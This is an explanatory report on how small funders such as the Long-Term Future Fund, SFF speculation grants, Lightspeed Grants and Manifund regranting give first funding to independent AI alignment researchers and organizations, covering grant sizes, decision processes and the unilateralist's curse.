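# Regranting and small grants as first funding for independent AI alignment organizations

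## What first funding is and who provides it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. AI companies and universities employ many of the people who do this work. Others work alone or in small nonprofits they founded, and live on grants. Since 2017, a few small funders have specialised in giving these people their first funding: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with its speculation grants, Lightspeed Grants, and Manifund with its regranting programme.

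The sums are small for philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. EA Funds also says the fund was the first to support many organizations and people who later did well. How much credit a funder deserves for that success depends on how much the first grant helped the recipient.

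### Salary, compute and a legal home

Most of a first grant goes to living costs. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed typical cases in its June 2022 public update, including $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary and compute (processor time for training and running models) (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its grants for training and career changes ranged from $1,450 to $175,000, depending on the length of the work and the person's seniority. Someone who cannot get such a grant in time usually has an alternative. EA Funds mentions a PhD or a secure job, which covers living costs but may take the person away from the project for years.

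Lack of a legal home can hold up a project that already has a willing donor, because charitable money comes with rules about who may receive it. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a nonprofit either to have charity status or to sit under an organization that has it, and it will not recommend money to an individual who has no fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. The arrangement is common even among funders. Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that EA Funds was itself a project under two sponsoring charities, Effective Ventures in Britain and its American counterpart.

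These needs tend to produce a sequence. A researcher starts on a personal grant that covers some months of salary. If the work attracts a second person or a larger donor, the project moves under a fiscal sponsor, which can hold its money and put people on a payroll. Once the budget justifies a board, separate accounts and an application for charity status, the founders incorporate. Some projects stay with a sponsor for years, and some founders incorporate on the first day, but a project's stage determines which funders can help it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules exclude a lone researcher without a sponsor. In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a volunteer fundraiser found that fund's process better suited to organizations and called the Long-Term Future Fund "for a long time by far the best fund focused on individuals". Someone with inside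 knowledge of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process replied to the review and counted roughly four individuals among the grantees of the latest round.

Grants to individuals were also among those that caused legal complexity for the charity behind the Long-Term Future Fund, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) by Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years. Some newer programmes handle this complexity themselves. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, acts as fiscal sponsor to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, as its founder Oliver Habryka explained in *Lightcone Commons* (2026).

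### Why large funders seldom write a $25,000 cheque

Before making a grant, a funder has to read the plan, talk to a referee or two, consider how the project could do harm, check for conflicts of interest and draw up an agreement. Much of this takes about as long for a $25,000 grant as for a $1 million one. For example, a hypothetical programme officer who works 1,500 hours a year and spends 20 hours on each grant can make 75 grants a year. These would total less than $2 million at $25,000 each, but $75 million at $1 million each. A foundation with hundreds of millions to give and a small staff will therefore set a minimum grant size, even if its staff suspect that small grants do more good per dollar.

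Funders that make small grants say that larger funders have, in practice, a minimum grant size. Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considers a grant of less than $200,000. EA Funds argues that at the scale of institutional funders "evaluating smaller grants or replying within weeks is rarely practical". Both organizations cite this gap when raising money, so they have a reason to emphasize it, and neither says how much an evaluation costs.

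The FTX Future Fund's accounts are better evidence because the fund made grants of every size and published the breakdown. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The 119 for less than $50,000 made up 45 per cent of the decisions and about $2 million, or 1.5 per cent, of the money. The 41 largest, at $500,000 or more each, accounted for $109 million.

Regrantors made 110 of the FTX Future Fund's 119 grants of less than $50,000. Regranting means giving a chosen person a budget of donors' money to grant at their own discretion. That person often already knows the applicant, or knows someone who does, so much of the evaluation is done before the application is written. The fund still screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications but produced only six of the small grants,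 and staff found the reading slow and the results middling. The fund estimated that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

A funder can lower the cost of an evaluation by using people with local knowledge or by looking less closely. By 2023, Bergal wrote, a single fund manager examined most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, with her giving them a second look. The saving is limited, because an oddly structured $20,000 grant to an individual can take more of a lawyer's time than a large one to a university.

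### First, largest, decisive

First funding is the first outside money a researcher or new organization receives for a project, even if later funding is larger. It excludes the founder's savings, and an established researcher who starts a new project can receive it again. The definition covers only the timing of a grant, which is useful because people can easily go from saying a grant came first to claiming more than its timing shows.

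An organization's or researcher's first funder is not always its largest. If a researcher gets $25,000 from one fund in March and $400,000 from another the next year, the first funding came from the smaller grant, even though the larger one provided most of the budget. The fund that makes a grant may also get its own money from a larger funder. Around 2023, about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Projects that got their first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund were therefore often funded partly by Open Philanthropy.

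A stronger claim, about the first grant's counterfactual effect, is that the project would have died or never begun without it. Knowing which funder paid first is not enough to establish this. EA Funds writes that a first $25,000 is "often the difference between a pilot running or not". This is plausible for someone choosing between a grant and a job offer, but EA Funds gives no count of pilots that stopped for lack of the money. Staff at the FTX Future Fund expected that the best projects they found themselves would largely get funded anyway, and their experience bore this out. They said that a majority of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, but another funder may have known about those projects. Manifund tries to address this problem in advance by asking its regrantors to look for people in their own networks whom the largest funder has not yet heard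 of.

A small grant from a respected researcher also serves as an endorsement. It shows other funders that someone competent has looked at the project, which can be worth more than the money. Manifund gives the example of Timaeus, an alignment research organization. Two Manifund regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, commented publicly on the project early on, and Manifund believes that this "likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF" (the Survival and Flourishing Fund), though SFF's evaluators might have liked the application just as well without the comments. Endorsement also has a formal effect at SFF, where a speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round.

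### The four routes

| Route | Operator | Source of money | Years active | Typical grant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | EA Funds | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | 2017–2026 | About $42,000 on average | Part-time fund managers |
| Speculation grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Since 2022 | No standard size; a speculator typically has $400,000 to give | One speculator |
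| Lightspeed Grants | Lightcone Infrastructure | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | Open to requests from $5,000 to $5 million | About five evaluators, whose valuations an algorithm combines |
| Manifund regranting | Manifund | Donors, who had given $2.25 million for 2025 when that year's programme opened | Since 2023 | $5,000 to $50,000 | One regrantor |

The column of typical grants mixes different kinds of figures. The Long-Term Future Fund's figure is the mean over the fund's lifetime, which a few large grants pull up. Manifund's is the range of grant sizes it wants regrantors to make from their budgets of $100,000 or more. Lightspeed's shows only what applicants could request. For speculation grants, the table gives the approver's budget, as stated in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025).

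Two of the four routes draw on money from Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, who pays for all the speculation grants and was the main funder of Lightspeed. An applicant whom one programme rejected could still apply to the other and have different people judge the application, but a change in Tallinn's priorities would affect both.

### From 2017 to 2026

Parikh recalls that few others made grants in AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017. The fund stayed small for years. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. After Bergal became chair in February 2021, it replaced its three application rounds a year with rolling applications.

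The choice of funders widened in early 2022. In January the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organizations. This was part of a new programme that began with about 20 people and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. In late February the FTX Future Fund opened to the public and tried out regranting with another 20 people, and by early April it had more than 100 regrantors. By the middle of June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. That is nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence, though the FTX money covered many other subjects and only about $11 million went to AI.

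FTX collapsed in November 2022, and on the 10th the Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes the letter, in which the team feared that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". People who had counted on those grants, some of whom had presumably turned down other work, needed other funding, as did everyone who would have applied to the regrantors next.

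Many of them turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. For calendar year 2022, the fund counted about 250 grants worth some $10 million. Bergal names the collapse as one cause of the strain on the fund: applications rose, each decision became harder and mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, and at least one fund manager was busy with the aftermath. But rolling applications had already increased the workload, and much of the year to March 2023 came before the collapse in November.

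FTX regrants below $50,000 came to only about $2 million, which one rich donor could have replaced. But there were 110 of them in under four months, and more than 100 people had been able to approve such grants. For first funding, losing those people may have done more harm than losing the money. The loss of larger grants caused a different problem, because organizations that had relied on FTX for hundreds of thousands of dollars now competed for the remaining funding.

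Two programmes followed in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, opened Lightspeed Grants that summer with a budget of $5 million, and Manifund began regranting. Lightspeed's organizers said they started it because applying to existing funders, including those where Habryka had worked, was slow and laborious, and because interest in the dangers of AI had recently surged, so repairing the damage does not fully explain both programmes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants also grew, and by February 2025 it had about 40 speculators with some $20 million between them, five times the original budget.

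The available funders changed again in 2026. EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund, with full-time staff and about $1 million in initial funding. Its grants will typically stay below $150,000. Lightcone Commons took applications for its first round until 23 August and planned to announce its recommendations around 23 October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued, with an estimated $20 million to $40 million for the year across all its rounds, some of which cover subjects far from AI. Donors have little evidence for judging the newest of these funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses funds for donors, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund, but in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* it declined to apply that evaluation to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

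## How Manifund regranting lets one person decide alone

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced that fund's trial in *The Future Fund's regranting program*, reasoning that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities. None of the first regrantors worked for the fund. Each received a budget that expired after six months and had to find projects, deal with grantees and take responsibility for the quality of the grants. According to the announcement, the fund preferred people without easy access to money and was less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruism funders already supported. It kept the list of regrantors private.

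*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that by June the fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors' budgets, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether its own staff later supported the projects the regrantors had started. More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants on a short form. The fund assigned some participants to the two groups at random, which could have shown whether having a budget leads to better grants.

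The early results were mixed. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, wrote to him and got him funding to work on biosecurity policy. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. Staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. That figure mostly reflects large regrants, since 11 regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million total. Staff could have disagreed with every regrant below $50,000 and changed the figure by only about six percentage points.

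One of the large regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market company. Austin Chen, one of its founders, launched Manifund's regranting programme in July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed, with Rachel Weinberg as its engineer. They changed the model in three ways. Manifund publishes every grant with the regrantor's name, any donor can add to a regrantor's budget, and the first regrantors were volunteers. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

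### From a donor to a bank account

In April 2026, Joel Becker, a researcher who first held a Manifund budget in 2023, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. He was the only regrantor to contribute, and no committee voted on the grant.

Such a grant starts with a donor, who gives money to Manifold for Charity, the American charity behind Manifund. The donor can support the programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust or nominate a new one. Manifund asks for an extra 5 per cent towards its own costs.

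The regrantor then looks for projects. Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. Anyone can also post a proposal on its website, where regrantors and strangers can comment on it and add money. Lyptus had a proposal there for bridge funding, which keeps a group going until it finds longer-term support. Becker had commented on it before he made these grants.

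When a regrantor commits money, they write a public explanation. According to *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's index of all the regrants, Becker praised the competence of the group's leader and acknowledged that his colleagues' opinions had heavily influenced him. Some explanations run to several paragraphs, but some grants in the index have none.

Before paying a grant, Manifund's staff check that the project is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. They refuse political campaigns and look more closely at companies and at a regrantor's own projects. Manifund's rules allow staff to veto a grant for any reason, but also commit them to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". In practice, the regrantor decides whether a project is worth funding.

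Once staff approve the grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the website. The recipient signs a grant agreement and withdraws the money by bank transfer. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor.

Publishing everything excludes some projects. Manifund tells applicants with sensitive work to go to other funders, and its rules still name the Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed. In 2023, Chen put the chance that the policy would change within a year at perhaps 30 per cent, but three years later the index still lists each grant with its regrantor and amount.

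### Budgets and grants by year

| Programme | Regrantors | Budget for each | Money available | Money granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | More than 100 | $100,000 to a few million dollars | More than $100 million | About $31 million by mid-June |
| Manifund, from July 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 | About $2 million for the first six months | About $3.1 million by March 2025 |
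| Manifund, 2025 cycle | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised at launch | About $2 million |
| Manifund, 2026 plan | 10 to 15, or about 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2 million as a minimum, $5 million as the target | Not applicable |

An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the 2023 funding. The $3.1 million in the table covers 2023 and 2024. We calculated it by subtracting the $2.0 million Manifund granted in its 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, from the $5.1 million it reports granting since the programme began. Manifund's 2026 fundraising post gives a slightly higher figure of $5.2 million for the regranting budget to date.

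Most regrants are very small. The index lists 146 for the 2025 cycle, and half of them were for about $6,000 or less. They paid for things like a poster presentation, a trip to a conference or a few months of programming. Only six were for more than $50,000, but these made up almost a third of the money.

Much of the money went to established organizations, for which a grant is rarely first funding. Manifund advises regrantors that an organization that has raised more than $1 million should already be known to the large funders. Yet about 30 per cent of the 2025 money went to three organizations with track records: Lightcone Infrastructure, Apart Research and Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, admitted that Lightcone was not the kind of project he had meant to fund. Other regrantors argued that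 Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual sources. That is a sensible reason to support it, but large funders already know Lightcone and have decided not to fund it, or not to fund it fully.

### What Manifund planned for 2026

In its fundraising post, Manifund proposed to repeat the 2025 programme with 10 to 15 regrantors if it raised $2 million. If it raised $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a record of good grants and $50,000 each to 20 more. These starting budgets total $4 million, and the remaining $1 million could go to regrantors who did well. In a companion post, Manifund named 34 people it wanted as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed, and proposed giving each $50,000 if it raised $2 million. The two posts therefore describe different programmes for $2 million, with the first giving larger budgets to fewer people.

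Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and it says that in the past they had good judgement but no ready money. For people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026, Manifund offers to handle the agreements, payments and fiscal sponsorship while they choose the grants. Someone who funds the whole budget is a donor with administrative help, since nobody has delegated money to them. The offer also covers loans and investments in companies, and any proceeds normally return to the regrantor's account for further use.

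The pilot for this arrangement was a programme of microgrants, which are small enough to need very little paperwork. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, asked Chen for help with the logistics and opened the programme the same day. Each grant is $10,000, and Gao had made ten by early July 2026, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. He asked for "unusual ambitious ideas - things that others might be hesitant to fund".

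Manifund also works with grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money. Its founders argued in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that AI safety would soon receive billions of dollars but not have enough grantmakers to distribute it, especially in small amounts. Anton Makiievskyi, who started the project, funded a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Chen advises the team and Manifund pays out the grants. The round had a priority deadline of 13 July 2026, with decisions promised by 28 July.

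The first reviewers for that round were Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors, so an applicant whom these three had already declined to fund at Manifund would have faced the same judges again. But the organizers also set aside $100,000 in regranting budgets for the best commenters on the site, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. This could bring in people whom nobody at Manifund knows, chosen for their public assessments of other people's projects.

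The plan for employees to fund their own budgets depends on the value of their shares. Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026) that Anthropic has since gone public. A listing generally makes shares easier to sell, but Chen also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that other major donors, including Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. In a crash, the new regrantors and the older funders could run short of money at the same time.

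### Taste, dealflow and hustle

In 2023 the anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund chose those with $50,000. Manifund also took applications for the role. In *what we're funding (week 1)* (2023), Chen counted 15 applications, of which two had been accepted and four shortlisted. That month he applied to Lightspeed Grants for money to give budgets to 5 to 20 "offbeat individuals", including people with no connection to effective altruism.

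In its 2026 list, Manifund says it looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle". Taste means good judgement of people and projects, preferably with a record of backing something early that later did well. Dealflow is an investors' term for the supply of opportunities that reach a person through their work. For example, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, mentors many junior researchers and hears about their plans before a foundation would. Hustle is the willingness to look for projects and follow them up. Manifund suggests at least five hours a month but accepts busier people whose jobs bring them good leads.

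Manifund also tries to cover different places, research subjects and rival AI companies, and mostly avoids people who already have an easy way to direct grants. However, it gave Aidan O'Gara a budget in 2025 although he already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, partly because he could then support projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. For 2026, Manifund planned to invite more professional grantmakers for similar reasons.

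Manifund's choice of Weinberg caused a dispute as soon as the programme opened. An anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that she had a $50,000 budget although she was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was Chen's girlfriend, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before, that he had consulted the charity's board of advisors before hiring her, and that their budgets were mainly for testing the website. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker and said she had at first told Chen she did not want the role. But she said that making real grants had helped her improve the site, and she thought the money would otherwise have stayed in the bank.

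Several people accepted the case for testing but thought the budget was too large, and suggested $5,000 or $10,000. Chen answered that $10,000 would cover only one typical grant. Another commenter thought that the donor was the person entitled to object, and Chen said that he had told the donor in advance. The donor's consent does not settle whether a charity's founders should choose themselves, which donors to later rounds would also want to know. Weinberg's grants don't help much in judging the choice. She was an early backer of Timaeus, which Manifund considers its best grant, but she gave money after Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had funded and endorsed the project.

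One commenter also criticized the makeup of the group, arguing that if regranting works by reaching people large funders do not know, regrantors with overlapping social networks waste much of the advantage. The commenter could see nobody from Africa or Latin America among the first 14. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had almost no effect on what he funded. Weinberg conceded that the group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and did not even have many people from Britain. The problem remains, as the 2026 list's category for people with unusual networks contains one name, a college student on leave to work at an AI safety organization.

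### The first $100,000 and the last

Donors can reasonably ask why they should trust part-time volunteers over full-time grantmakers. Manifund answers that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". This could be true even if professionals are better grantmakers on average.

It assumes that a grantmaker funds the best projects first, so each additional $100,000 does less good than the one before. This is plausible for a funder that has already funded its strong applicants, but less so for one that turns down good applicants for lack of money, because its last $100,000 is still well spent.

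Regranting also assumes that every grantmaker sees only part of the field. Their contacts, location and expertise limit what they notice, so a part-time regrantor may know of excellent projects that a professional grantmaker has never considered. The Future Fund's experience supports this, since its staff had not known about most of the projects that regrantors brought them. But many of its regrantors made no grants, which suggests that plenty of well-connected people do not have $100,000 worth of good ideas ready. Manifund's regrantors also spent more slowly than Chen expected in 2023, although those in the 2025 cycle spent nearly all of their money.

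The argument also assumes that the part-time regrantor will recognize good projects and choose them over more familiar ones, which is its weakest premise. Manifund supports it with half a dozen successes selected in hindsight. These show that some regrantors chose well, but not how a typical regrant compares with a professional grantmaker's marginal grant. The Future Fund planned to review its regrants systematically after its trial ended in the autumn of 2022, but the fund collapsed that November.

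Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to small budgets. Suppose a foundation's last grants do 3 units of good per dollar. A researcher knows two gifted students whom nobody has funded and can spend $100,000 on them at 6 units per dollar, but has no other idea worth more than 2. Moving $100,000 from the foundation to the researcher gains 300,000 units, but moving another $100,000 loses at least 100,000. The argument therefore supports giving $50,000 to each of many people, and supports a $200,000 budget only for someone whose later grants have been about as good as their first.

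Manifund has two other arguments for regranting that do not depend on this comparison. The first is that it can add a regrantor or raise a budget with little delay, whereas foundations struggle to hire and train grantmakers quickly. The second is that regranting trains people. Becker started as a regrantor in 2023 and by 2025 was on the technical staff of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, though he might have got the job without a regranting budget.

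### When any one of ten people can say yes

Letting many people act alone has a known drawback, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group can take an action without the others' consent, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. Even if everyone is careful and well-meaning, the group will act too often, because one person's mistake is enough to make the action happen.

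Suppose ten regrantors look at a bad project, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten turn it down is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 65 per cent. With 34 regrantors, the number on Manifund's list for 2026, that chance rises to 97 per cent. If two of the ten had to agree, it would fall from 65 to 26 per cent, and if six had to agree, it would be almost zero.

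By the same arithmetic, letting one regrantor decide alone helps good projects that are hard to recognize. If each of the ten regrantors has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing the merit of an odd but excellent proposal, the chance that at least one funds it is 97 per cent. If six had to agree, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. If two had to agree, it would still be 85 per cent, which is a small loss for a large reduction in mistakes. But the second person would have to find time to read the proposal, and for a $3,000 travel grant that may not be worthwhile.

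The example probably overstates the danger. Most regrantors never look at most proposals, and if only three consider the bad project, its chance of funding falls to 27 per cent. Regrantors who share friends and assumptions also tend to make the same mistakes, which brings that chance closer to the 10 per cent for a single regrantor. But they also tend to overlook the same good projects. Recruiting people from more varied backgrounds, as the critics of the first group wanted, would find more neglected projects but also make the curse worse.

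Small grants limit the damage if a bad project merely wastes money. A 65 per cent chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $13,000, which a donor may accept in return for an occasional great success. But even a $10,000 grant can be enough for a project to do harm out of proportion to its cost, for instance by publishing a dangerous technique or antagonizing officials whom other groups need to persuade. Some regrants are also much larger. When a former member of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended averaging several people's votes in 2023, Chen agreed that this made sense above some threshold and suggested $100,000. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors made four grants of about that size or more without needing anyone else's vote, including $200,000 from Nanda to Forethought.

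Public proposals let other people raise objections before a grant is paid, and a regrantor who publicly backs a bad grant may lose influence or a future budget. But visitors can see who funded a project and usually can't see who read the proposal and decided against it. A regrantor who finds an unfunded project therefore cannot easily tell whether nine colleagues rejected it or never saw it. Careful regrantors try to find out. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he wrote that it had fallen through the cracks of the funding system, so its lack of money was not a warning sign. Public support can also mislead, because regrantors who follow a respected colleague add money without adding an independent judgement. Twelve of the 20 projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle had more than one regrantor behind them, and some of that apparent agreement may be imitation.

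Manifund's veto offers some further protection. In the example, a check that stopped four out of five bad grants would reduce the 65 per cent to 13 per cent. The Future Fund's staff found few harmful regrants in their screening, and thought they might also have blocked some good ones. Manifund's staff can likewise block a grant that looks harmful, but they have promised strong deference, so they will probably do so only in clear cases.

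The curse is most serious when regrantors look for projects that others avoid, as Gao does with his microgrants and as Manifund hoped O'Gara would. If other funders hesitate because a project is strange or bad for their reputation, a regrantor can do a great deal of good by funding it. But they may also hesitate because they have spotted a danger. To learn which reason applies, a regrantor would have to ask the funders who said no, and Manifund does not require this.

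## How the Long-Term Future Fund decided by part-time committee

The Long-Term Future Fund also made one person responsible for each application, but colleagues could score it too, and the fund based its decision on the average score. Nearly all of these people had other jobs, often in the kind of work the fund supported.

In its first year the fund spent little of its money. Its grant manager, Nick Beckstead, was also a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and later worked at the FTX Future Fund. By April 2018 he had made one grant, of about $14,000, and more than $1 million remained unspent. By mid-2020 five managers shared the work.

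### From an open form to a payment

Anyone could apply through a form on the fund's website, without an introduction. In the 11 months to March 2024, the fund rejected 153 of 825 applications without a full evaluation, a practice grantmakers call desk rejection.

The chair assigned each of the other applications to one fund manager, called the principal investigator. That manager weighed the grant's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could then add their scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

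Suppose a recent graduate asks for $50,000 to study how language models represent facts. The principal investigator gives the application a 4, and two colleagues give it 2.5 and 2, for an average of about 2.83. With the same scores, the fund would have made this grant in June 2023 and rejected it in August.

Negative scores gave the committee some protection against one person's mistake. If the principal investigator gives a project a 5 and a colleague gives it a 4, the average is 4.5. If a third manager suspects the project will do harm and gives it −3, the average falls to 2.0, below all three thresholds. At Manifund, a regrantor's colleagues can object in public but cannot outvote the person with the budget.

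As a rule of thumb, the managers also leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited about it and the others were more neutral (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). They had hits-based giving in mind, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes should make up for the rest. On this view, a project that thrills one manager is more likely to be one of those successes than a project the whole committee mildly approves of.

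Averaging fits this rule only when the threshold is low. If the principal investigator gives a 5, two colleagues need to give only 0.5 each for the average to reach 2.0, but 1.85 each for it to reach 2.9. Raising the threshold therefore required more agreement between managers as well as better projects, and the fund may have rejected some unusual proposals that only one manager believed in.

The managers disagreed about a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that had built or maintained about 15 projects for the AI safety community, many of them websites. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two colleagues who examined it in detail doubted that it met the funding threshold. Some managers worried that the group was doing too much at once and that its websites would give newcomers a poor first impression of AI safety. Oliver Habryka argued that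 good infrastructure often helps people in ways that are hard to document. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

The exact scores are not very informative. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the threshold, so they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. By 2023, most applications had one evaluator and a second look from the chair, so the score was often not a committee average.

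After approval, the money still had to pass through EA Funds and the charity behind it. Some grantees, including Alignment Ecosystem Development, used a fiscal sponsor. When Zhang and colleagues reported on the 11 months to March 2024, the fund had recommended $6.3 million and paid $5.4 million. The fund never paid some approved grants because the applicants withdrew, as three did in late 2021.

For a researcher's stipend, managers often started from about 70 per cent of what they thought the person could earn in industry. Habryka used this rule when he recommended $220,000 for a year of Alex Turner's alignment research. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from leaving for industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). He added that self-employed people need 20 to 40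 per cent more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

### The grants and the acceptance rates

More than half of the fund's 820-odd grants, and about half of its $35 million, went out in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024.

| Period | Grants paid | Money paid | Average grant | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
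| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 | – | 16% |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2.1 million | $61,000 | 54% | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 | 50% | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | $38,000 | 24% | 19% |

The 54 per cent acceptance rate comes from *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The fund had accepted only about one application in six in 2020, so the later decline was from unusually high rates in 2021 and 2022. The managers had sought money from institutional funders so that they could make every grant they thought good enough, and they received two large grants at the end of 2021. The rates also depend on who applied. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and the newer applicants may have been stronger or weaker than the earlier ones.

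Grant sizes varied widely around the average, and one donor calculated in 2023 that 90 per cent of them fell between $2,000 and $169,000. At the lower end, Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical project in AI safety, a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. Chad DeChant received $90,000 to finish his doctorate. He had changed supervisors to work on getting AI systems to report accurately on their own actions, and his new supervisor had no money for him.

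Some grants to individuals were large and hard to judge. In late 2021 the fund gave a student $250,000 for four years of tuition and living costs at the University of California San Diego, in the hope that he would go on to reduce biological risks. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the application, worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

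Grants to new groups usually paid for a few salaries and setup costs. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent nonprofit, and needed $257,000 for legal costs, three months of a founder's salary and its first two hires. Another funder covered $80,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund paid the other $177,000, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*. The centre already had a record as a university group, so this was first funding only for the new organization. Leap Laboratories, which wanted to build tools for examining any kind of AI model, was closer to starting from nothing when the fund approved $195,000 for its first year. The fund also gave $316,000 in June 2022 to SERI MATS, a programme that paired new alignment researchers with experienced mentors.

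### The shortage of 2023

The fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve and hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

The managers had already raised the threshold at the end of 2022, after FTX collapsed. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have turned down 28 per cent of its earlier 2022 grants under the new threshold. In the summer of 2023 the managers also put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 per cent of grants still above it. The fund did not tell some applicants about the hold. One wrote that the fund had not answered two emails in four months, and a staff member apologized.

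The fund published invented but representative applications to show donors what each level of funding would buy over six months. With $1 million, it might pay a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning $120,000 for a year's work on a new way to study language models. It would need closer to $5 million to also give a promising master's graduate $75,000 for nine months of work on safety tests with a senior researcher. At $7.5 million, it might give $85,000 to someone whose previous grant had produced no substantial results. The threshold in August 2023 fell between the first two levels, so the shortage of money was affecting people the managers thought well worth supporting.

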